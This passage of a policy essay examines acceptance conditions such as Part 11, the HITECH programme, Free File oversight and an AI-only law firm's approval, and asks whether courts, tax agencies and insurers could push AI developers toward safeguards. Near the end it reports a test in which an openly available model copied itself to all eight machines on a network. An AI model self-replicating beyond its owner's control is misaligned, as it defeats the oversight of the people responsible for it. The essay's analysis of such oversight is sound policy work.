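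The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Both found that the payments made hospitals adopt sooner. Dranove and colleagues counted a hospital as an adopter once it signed a contract for an advanced system, and their data end in 2011, before the penalties began. *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*, which uses another common measure, reports that 9.4% of hospitals had electronic records in 2008 and 83.8% in 2015. It is still uncertain how many hospitals would have delayed for long without the payments.

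Buying the software did not necessarily improve care. *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds* reviews earlier research and describes fairly strong evidence that electronic records make hospitals safer. But studies had found no effect on spending per patient from meeting the programme's requirements, and results on patient satisfaction were mixed.

### Sixteen drug codes

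One vendor, eClinicalWorks, allegedly cheated on its certification test. Its software was supposed to retrieve any drug code from a complete database, but the test needed only 16 codes, so the company typed those directly into the program, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*. The government also alleged that the software did not accurately log users' actions, sometimes failed to check reliably for dangerous drug interactions, and did not meet the requirements for moving patients' data to another vendor's product.

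The certifying body did not uncover this. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City, sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and share any money recovered. The law applied because doctors had claimed federal money for using certified software, so a vendor that obtained its certificate dishonestly would have caused them to submit false claims. In 2017 the company and several employees agreed to pay $155 million, which also settled allegations that it had paid customers to promote the product. Delaney received about $30 million. No court decided whether the allegations were true.

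As part of the settlement, eClinicalWorks accepted five years of outside supervision of its software quality. It also had to give customers corrected versions and let them move their data to a competitor, both free of charge. This was probably better for patients than banning the product at once, since many doctors kept their records in it.

The programme's checks on software after installation "were never effective", according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*. A product can pass in a laboratory and still work badly in a hospital that has configured it differently, so testing only before installation misses much of what matters to patients.

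Doctors complained that the software was slow and awkward to use. The requirements may have made this worse, because hospitals earned money for completing set digital tasks, such as collecting data and tracking the volume of secure messages, whether or not those tasks fitted the way doctors and nurses worked. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services to populations* reports that critics called the result "check the box" compliance.

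Records also often didn't move with patients from one hospital to another. In 2015 the federal office for health technology told Congress that some vendors and hospitals were deliberately obstructing the exchange of data, and Congress banned "information blocking" the following year. The vendors and hospitals had commercial reasons to do this. Customers are less likely to leave a vendor if they would lose their data, and patients may stay with a hospital if they can't easily take their records elsewhere. Certification could show that software was able to send a record, but not that a hospital would send it.

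### Electronic records at drug companies

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, medical devices and most food. It used its general powers over these products to issue 21 CFR Part 11, a rule on electronic records and signatures that took effect in August 1997. Companies whose systems meet Part 11's conditions may keep electronic records instead of the paper ones that other FDA rules require.

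Suppose a drug company tests a batch of tablets that must contain at least 95% of the stated dose. The result is 94%. An analyst deletes it, repeats the test, gets 96% and reports only that. Part 11 contains three kinds of control that make this harder to hide:

- Validation: the company must show that its system works accurately and reliably and can reveal altered records. It might run samples of known strength through the system and compare the results.
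- Audit trail: the system must automatically record who created, changed or deleted an entry and when, without erasing the earlier value. The 94% would still be there.
- Signature controls: an electronic signature must belong to one person, whose identity the company has verified. It must show her name, the date and time, and what she meant by signing, such as that she reviewed or approved the record.

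The last requirement is unusually precise because a Part 11 signature records what the signer did, whereas a reader of a signed medical note has to work that out. The audit trail is useful only if somebody reads it.

FDA inspectors check compliance when they visit a company. The agency does not certify software in advance, so each company has to validate its own system and pay for the work, even if hundreds of others use the same product.

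Companies soon objected to the cost. The FDA's enforcement policy and several draft guides on matters such as validation and time stamps raised further concerns about the expense, according to PharmTech (2003). The agency was also moving towards risk-based inspections of drug factories. In February 2003 it withdrew the policy and the drafts, as BioPharm International (2003) reported, and began to re-examine the rule.

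In its final guidance, *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003), the FDA adopted a narrower reading of which records the rule covers. It also stopped enforcing some of Part 11's own requirements for validation, audit trails, and keeping and copying records, and it relaxed the rule for systems in use before August 1997. It acknowledged concerns that broad readings of the rule would discourage new technology and cost far more than expected without much benefit to public health. Companies still had to control access and signatures, and other FDA rules on accurate records still applied.

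Under the guidance, companies should base the amount of validation and tracking on the risk a system poses to product quality and safety. A word processor used only to write procedures needs no validation, but a system that decides whether tablets are strong enough does. Many people in the industry welcomed the change, according to an article in PharmTech. The FDA said its restraint would apply during its review, but more than 20 years later it still lists the guidance as final.

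Nobody seems to have compared drug companies under Part 11 with similar ones outside it, so its effect on the quality of medicines is unknown. The rule clearly produced a lot of paperwork. It may also have slowed the improvement in record-keeping it was meant to bring about, because companies that found it too expensive could keep using paper records, which have no automatic audit trail.

### When does a condition work?

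A condition has the most force when it applies to something that filers can't do without. Preparers, for example, need to e-file. Few hospitals could do without Medicare's money, so 98% of US hospitals took part in the HITECH programme. Part 11 had less force because drug companies could use paper instead. An agency in that position can apply equivalent conditions to the alternative, or keep the new method cheap enough that people still choose it.

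The agency also needs a requirement it can test, and a test that is hard to game. The eClinicalWorks test failed because the company knew which 16 codes it needed. If the tester had drawn codes at random from the whole database after the company submitted its product, typing in a few answers would have been useless. Testing more codes would also help, because software missing 5% of all codes would pass a test of 20 random codes 36% of the time, but a test of 100 only 0.6% of the time. The IRS could make its own test harder to game by keeping some of its sample returns secret.

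Finally, filers have to believe that the agency will refuse them. The IRS has never removed a company from Free File, according to TIGTA's *Improvements Are Needed to Ensure Oversight of and Increase Participation* (2024). Free File is a partnership in which software companies offer free tax preparation to people below an income limit. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission warned five tax companies, four of them current or former partners, about using customers' confidential data without consent. In 2024 a current partner agreed to pay $14.9 million to settle claims that it had shared such data, though it denied wrongdoing. Free File's managers told TIGTA that they would not remove a partner over allegations. The IRS's lawyers also read the removal clause as covering attacks by outsiders, not a company's own decision to share data.

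The IRS's reluctance is understandable because it depends on these companies too. The 15 that made the voluntary security commitments transmitted 132.6 million returns in 2018, an average of nearly 9 million each. If the IRS cut one off in March, millions of people would have to find another way to file within weeks. The companies know this, so a threat of expulsion during the filing season isn't very credible.

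Smaller and earlier refusals are easier to carry out. The IRS can reject a test return in November without harming any taxpayers. Developers also need a new identification number for each product every year, and the IRS could withhold that number until a company sent in a clean security scan. Medicare could withhold a hospital's bonus without stopping the hospital from treating patients.

An acceptance condition may achieve only what it literally requires, even when the institution setting it can enforce it. The government could refuse to pay hospitals that didn't install certified record systems. Hospitals needed the money, and outside bodies tested the software. Hospitals installed the systems, but patients' records still often failed to reach the next hospital. To change that, the government would have had to make some of the money depend on whether the records arrived.

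## Can acceptance rules make AI systems safer?

Courts, tax agencies and insurers could try to pressure AI developers as Medicare's money pressured hospitals. They would refuse documents from AI systems that lack a particular safeguard. People who need their documents accepted would then look for systems that have it, and developers would add it to keep those customers. This condition is a safety requirement because it applies to the AI system itself, not just to one document.

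Each step can fail. The institution has to know which system produced a document and be willing to reject the document. Users have to find it easier to switch systems than to hide what they used, and developers have to lose more by ignoring the rule than by following it. The safeguard also has to prevent some harm. These steps have worked on a small scale at an English law firm.

### A law firm run by software

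Garfield.Law helps businesses in England and Wales recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. It began with debts of up to £10,000, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. Its AI assistant guides clients through the process up to trial and drafts simple court documents, including the particulars of claim, which set out what the claimant wants and why.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) licenses law firms in England and Wales, and Garfield was the first purely AI-based firm it approved. Before approving Garfield, the SRA looked at how the firm would check the quality of its work, keep client information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The assistant can't propose case law, an area where language models often invent things, and it takes a step only if the client approves. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces,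 and the firm must carry insurance.

The SRA had strong leverage because Garfield could not open as a regulated law firm without its approval. The SRA could also examine the system before any client relied on it. The ban on proposing case law is a safeguard because it removes a whole class of error. However, the SRA does not say whether it asked for the ban or Garfield had already designed the system that way.

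Garfield, an AI-powered law firm, won its first trial in 2026. Garfield prepared the case, but a human barrister argued it, and the dispute was about whether the parties had made an oral agreement and on what terms, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. One win is weak evidence about the quality of Garfield's other claims.

It is also unclear how closely a solicitor must supervise such a system. In 2026 the Court of Appeal ruled that people who are not authorised to conduct litigation may do so under the supervision of someone who is (Skelton, 2026, *A sigh of relief*), but that case was about human staff. The ruling overturned a stricter High Court decision, which Garfield's founder had said would not affect his firm because the technology was not conducting litigation (Legal Futures, *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*).

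The conditions in the SRA's statement all concern Garfield's service and the people behind it, not how the developer of an underlying language model tests or protects that model.

### What could a court, a tax agency or an insurer require?

Some safeguards, such as accuracy tests, logs of what the system did and security for the user's data, relate directly to the document. Others protect people who have nothing to do with it. A developer can test whether its model would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, report serious incidents to the authorities, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) from thieves who would run the model without restrictions.

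A court has clear authority over the papers people file. A judge can ask how a lawyer checked a brief, and could reasonably ask the lawyer to keep the software's log. But the judge would struggle to justify rejecting a claim for an unpaid invoice on the ground that the drafting software's developer had not tested whether it could help someone make biological weapons. The test has no bearing on the claim, and the claimant is entitled to a hearing. Courts also have no engineers who could evaluate the test.

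A tax agency can do more, because it already approves software. It could add AI errors to its sample returns and require reports of incidents that affect taxpayers. But wider requirements would stretch its powers. The IRS thought it needed explicit authority from Congress just to make tax software companies follow a common list of security controls, and protecting a language model's weights is further from its job of collecting tax.

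An insurer can demand more when it sells cover than when it handles claims. If Tara Black claims for a burst pipe, the insurer must investigate reasonably and can't refuse an honest claim just because she used an untested chatbot. But if an AI developer wants to buy liability insurance, the insurer can ask about anything that might lead to a large loss, including theft of the model's weights. In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher (2026) suggests that insurers might insist on outside assessors to reduce their exposure. This is probably the best route any of these institutions has to the wider safeguards, although it depends on selling cover rather than accepting claims.

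### Relying on a gatekeeper

An institution without engineers could ask for a certificate from someone who has them. The theory behind this goes back to *Gatekeepers* (1986), in which Kraakman asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they could have prevented but neither committed nor profited from. His gatekeepers are private parties, such as accountants and lawyers, who can disrupt a client's misconduct by refusing to cooperate.

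A gatekeeper usually has less to gain from misconduct than the client does, and more to lose. If an audit firm earns $1 million a year from one client and $100 million from others who value its reputation, covering up the first client's fraud risks far more income than it protects. Langenbucher explains that this no longer holds when one client pays most of the fees, or when nobody can tell afterwards that the gatekeeper failed. Gatekeeping also works best when the client needs the gatekeeper's approval, because otherwise a client who expects a refusal can choose not to ask.

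Outside approval is optional for most AI systems. Under the EU's AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems may assess their own compliance. Providers of certain biometric systems, including some for facial recognition, need an outside assessor unless they have fully applied official technical standards. An acceptance rule could make assessors more powerful, because a developer that needs a certificate to keep its customers would have to use an assessor.

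The developer could still look for a lenient assessor. Langenbucher warns that new assessment firms have little reputation to lose and may compete by giving overly favourable certificates, while established audit firms may sell consulting to the companies they assess. An institution would have to decide whose certificates to accept and what they must cover. It should also prefer narrow certificates. Honest assessors should agree on whether a system caught 98 of 100 planted errors, but they can disagree about whether it is "fair" or "explainable", since neither term has a settled meaning in AI.

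A regulator can also require the companies it supervises to police their suppliers. *The New Gatekeepers* describes firms that must reserve a contractual right to inspect third parties and must act against any violations they find. A tax agency could make tax software companies demand safeguards from their AI model suppliers. This would help an agency with few staff, though *The New Gatekeepers* warns that a badly designed scheme would give the firms unaccountable power. A small software company would also have trouble getting a large AI developer to agree to an inspection.

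### When does a developer comply?

A developer complies when the revenue that depends on acceptance exceeds the cost of compliance. Let *R* be its yearly revenue, *a* the share that comes from customers who need the institution to accept their documents, *q* the fraction of that revenue it would lose by not complying, and *C* the yearly cost of complying. The condition is

*a* × *q* × *R* > *C*.

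Suppose a specialist vendor earns $20 million a year from AI tax preparation software. All its customers need the IRS to accept their returns. If the IRS stopped accepting them, 90% of customers would leave and the vendor would lose $18 million a year. If the accuracy tests, logs and data security required by the IRS cost $2 million, the vendor would comply.

A developer of general models might have revenue of $20 billion, with 1% of it from people who use its chatbot to prepare tax returns. They copy the results into other software, so the IRS rarely learns which chatbot they used, and only one in ten would leave. The developer would lose 0.01 × 0.1 × $20 billion, or $20 million. To avoid that loss, it would add a $5 million logging feature but would not spend $500 million on protecting its weights and testing for dangerous capabilities.

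The $500 million cost would be worthwhile only if the developer would otherwise lose at least 2.5% of its revenue. If only one in ten affected customers would leave, at least a quarter of its revenue would have to come from people who need the institution's acceptance. The developer should really compare the cost with lost profit, however. If half of each lost dollar would have been profit, these thresholds double to 5% and half of revenue.

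Institutions would have more leverage if they acted together. Suppose courts, tax agencies, insurers and banks in several countries adopted the same standard, so that 10% of the developer's revenue came from customers who needed it to comply, and half of them would leave if it didn't. The developer would lose $1 billion by refusing, so it would comply. But the institutions would have to agree on a standard, and US federal judges have not even agreed on whether lawyers must disclose using AI.

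The general developer can also limit what it changes, for example by adding logs to a special edition for tax preparers but not to the ordinary chatbot. That would satisfy a tax agency that wanted better records, but it wouldn't benefit anyone else. Protecting the model's weights would benefit users of both editions if they run on the same model. Safeguards of this kind cost more, though, so an acceptance rule is less likely to produce them.

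A developer may already protect its weights for its own reasons. It would only have to pay an assessor to confirm this, so it would probably comply, but the rule would do little to improve its security.

### How strict should the standard be?

A stricter standard can leave systems less safe if developers stop trying to meet it. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) shows this with a model of AI agents that operate a user's account on a platform, such as an online shop. The platform may want to keep agents out to protect other users or its own business. Under the scheme Zhang and Xu favour, the platform can't refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent's expected harm is below a published limit.

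In the model, expected harm is

*K* = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁*i*),

where *i* is the developer's investment in the agent, ρ₀ is the harm to expect with no investment, and ρ₁ measures how well investment reduces it. Zhang and Xu set ρ₀ at 0.15 and ρ₁ at 2. A limit of 0.05 then requires an investment of 1, a limit of 0.03 requires 2, and a limit of 0.01 requires 7.

The developer seeks certification only if guaranteed access is worth the cost. If the user's investment stays the same, the value of that access rises in proportion to *i*^0.3, while the cost of the investment rises with *i*². Tightening the limit from 0.03 to 0.01 therefore makes access worth about 46% more but multiplies the investment cost by about 12. A developer that finds this too expensive stays uncertified and invests less than it would have under the looser limit.

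Zhang and Xu chose their numbers to illustrate the model, so a tax agency can't use them to set a real limit. But their scheme gives an agent that meets the standard a right to be admitted, a useful feature that most court rules on AI lack. A tax agency could offer something similar by processing returns from certified systems faster. Customers would then have a reason to choose those systems even if the agency could not detect uncertified ones.

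Certifiers also make mistakes. An unsafe system may pass, so the institution needs to monitor certified systems and be able to suspend them, and developers need a way to appeal if a safe system fails.

### Refusing unregistered agents

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a register that ties every AI agent to an identified person or company and to a record of what the agent may do. Organisations would refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues compare this to the registration of companies, vehicles and ships, which ensures that someone is answerable after an accident, though it does not prevent every accident.

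One argument for refusing unregistered AI agents is that any organisation can adopt the rule on its own, and each one that does adds to the pressure on owners to register their agents. Suppose registration costs an agent's owner $100 a year, and the agent deals with 50 organisations, each worth $10 a year to her. If five of them refuse unregistered agents, she loses $50 and doesn't register. If 11 refuse, she would lose $110, so she registers, and the other 39 benefit without having turned anyone away.

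The first organisations to adopt the rule would therefore lose business and gain little. An institution that people can't easily avoid, such as a tax agency, is better placed to start than an insurer with competitors. According to Blycha and colleagues, some banks already block other companies' agents from customer accounts because the banks can't tell what the customer authorised.

Owners might also register for the benefits. Blycha and colleagues describe a proposal by Kevin Werbach in which registration brings legal protections and the highest tier requires a surety bond, which sets money aside for claims. An institution that accepted only bonded agents would know that some money was available to recover if a document proved false.

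Registration shows who is responsible for an agent but not whether the agent is safe, since a company could register one that runs on a badly tested model. Blycha and colleagues are still specifying the protocol they recommend, and they have not yet published results from their simulations of how much harm it would prevent.

### Hidden use and copied text

A registered agent that files a document directly can present its credentials, but text copied from a chatbot carries no reliable trace of which chatbot produced it. Even a certified system may not be visible to the recipient. For instance, other law firms can offer Garfield under their own brand. The harder it is to identify the system, the lower *q* becomes and the less a developer has to fear from a refusal.

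Users can also write a document with an uncertified system and paste it into a certified one. This may not matter for safeguards that check the document itself. A certified system that checks every citation before filing can catch an invented case no matter who or what wrote the brief. An institution could therefore worry less about which system drafted a document and require a good final check.

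That solution does not work for the wider safeguards. Checking the citations does not protect the first model's weights, and the model's developer still keeps the customer. A court could ask the filer to name every system she used, but it would again have to rely on her honesty.

### Who takes the blame for a bad certificate?

People may assume a certificate covers more than the assessor checked. Langenbucher describes how TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, assessed a French manufacturer, PIP, under EU rules on medical devices. PIP had filled its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. A woman who sued TÜV argued that a simple look at PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

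In 2017 the EU's highest court held that medical device assessors had no general duty to make surprise inspections, examine individual devices or review the manufacturer's business records. Patients could not have known from the safety mark on a product how little the assessor had to check. Germany's highest civil court then cleared the assessor TÜV, but French courts found it negligent for the same conduct. EU rules now require unannounced visits.

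An AI certificate could mislead by seeming to shift responsibility to the software, much as naming a tool can. A lawyer might treat "certified" software as a reason not to read her brief. She might also ask the judge for leniency because she relied on an approved product. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) criticises enforcers for being lenient with companies that have relied on outside experts. It recommends giving companies credit for this reliance only if the experts face a real threat of liability, or at least have to be open about their work.

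The SRA's approach avoids much of the problem, since Garfield's solicitors remain responsible for its outputs despite the approval. A court could likewise keep the lawyer fully liable and treat the certificate only as evidence about the software. The assessor should also face some liability, but probably not for every error. Langenbucher argues that strict liability, which applies without proof of fault, would make assessors demand excessive precautions because AI standards are still vague. She would instead have them publish their general test methods and issue a short certificate or score for each system. Institutions could then see what the assessor had tested.

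### Small companies and people without lawyers

The $2 million compliance cost is 10% of the specialist vendor's revenue but 0.01% of the general developer's. A start-up with revenue of $1 million could not pay it. Established companies might therefore welcome a strict rule that keeps competitors out. Zhang and Xu recognise this danger and want published standards, refusals based on evidence, and a right of appeal. Those safeguards would prevent favouritism but would not make the tests cheaper. An agency could pay for the tests itself or require fewer of them for products with few users.

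A rule that only certified systems may prepare court documents could also hurt people who can't afford a lawyer. If certified systems charge a fee and general chatbots are free, the rule takes away the only help some of them have. But approval can also help people trust a cheaper service. Paul Philip, the SRA's chief executive, said when approving Garfield that "we cannot afford to pull up the drawbridge" on innovations that could benefit the public. Foot Anstey's *Garfield AI's first court victory* suggests that firms like Garfield may change the economics of low-value claims.

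People without lawyers account for most of the US cases in Damien Charlotin's record of AI falsehoods, so exempting them would leave much of the problem unaddressed. It would be better for a court to offer them a free certified system, if it could afford to. The court could start with a tool that only checks whether cited cases exist.

### Harm that involves no document

Someone who uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers does not need a court or tax agency to accept anything. An acceptance rule could protect the hospital only indirectly, by leading the developer to make the model safer for every user. Given the revenue condition, that is unlikely unless many large institutions act together. It is even less likely for a model whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker can run a copy whatever the developer does later.

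Registration might limit some harm from agents that act without an owner's control. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials, though the researchers had made breaking in trivially easy. If such an agent needed to buy computing power or sell its work, companies that admit only registered agents would turn it away. But the agent could still break into computers and use their processors, or deal with companies that don't ask for registration.

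Acceptance rules are seriously limited as a way to make AI systems safer, because institutions that receive documents can do little about the harms that worry safety researchers most, such as attacks on infrastructure or help with weapons.

### Regulation, liability and procurement

Acceptance rules are worth having only if they achieve something more cost-effectively than the alternatives. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) similarly argues that holding gatekeepers liable is justified only if this, combined with liability for individuals and companies, deters wrongdoing more cost-effectively than the alternatives.

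Direct regulation is the more obvious way to require the wider safeguards. A legislature can order a developer to test its model and protect the weights, and fine it if it refuses, whether or not any customer cares. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model has the heaviest duties under the Act, and can't avoid them by selling a separate version to tax preparers.

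Regulation has its own weaknesses. Legislators have to predict which risks will matter, and Langenbucher points out that they may regulate some that turn out to be trivial and miss others. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but the audit's main measure captures only some forms of discrimination. Regulators may also lack staff to check compliance. Langenbucher discusses a proposal for governments to license private regulators and require companies to buy their services. Companies could then no longer avoid the gatekeeper, but they might choose a lenient one.

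Liability does not require anyone to predict the harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats AI providers as manufacturers, and in some difficult cases it lets courts presume that a product was defective or caused the damage. A developer that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. But the payment comes after the injury, and a large enough catastrophe would cost more than any company could pay.

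Governments can also sue before such a catastrophe occurs. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. If the state wins, the case could put more pressure on developers to adopt the wider safeguards than any rule about court filings could.

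Procurement, the purchase of AI systems by governments, avoids the problem of hidden use. A government knows what it is buying and can put safety requirements in the contract. If it spent $600 million a year with the general developer and would switch to another supplier if the safeguards were missing, the developer would have good reason to spend $500 million on them. But a government that depends on the product can't make that threat very credibly, just as the IRS can't easily cut off a large tax software company during tax season.

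Acceptance rules are better suited to requiring safeguards against errors in the document, because the institution can see those errors. They can also support regulation. A tax agency could approve only software built on models that comply with a safety law, and leave the testing to the regulator that enforces the law. The agency would need legal authority to do this, but it would not need its own weapons experts to test the models.

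Institutions can also help without refusing any documents. Thousands of returns with the same wrong Roth IRA deduction could reveal a faulty AI product before its developer notices. The tax agency could report the pattern to the developer and a regulator. It would not need to know which chatbot each taxpayer had used, as long as the developer could reproduce the mistake.
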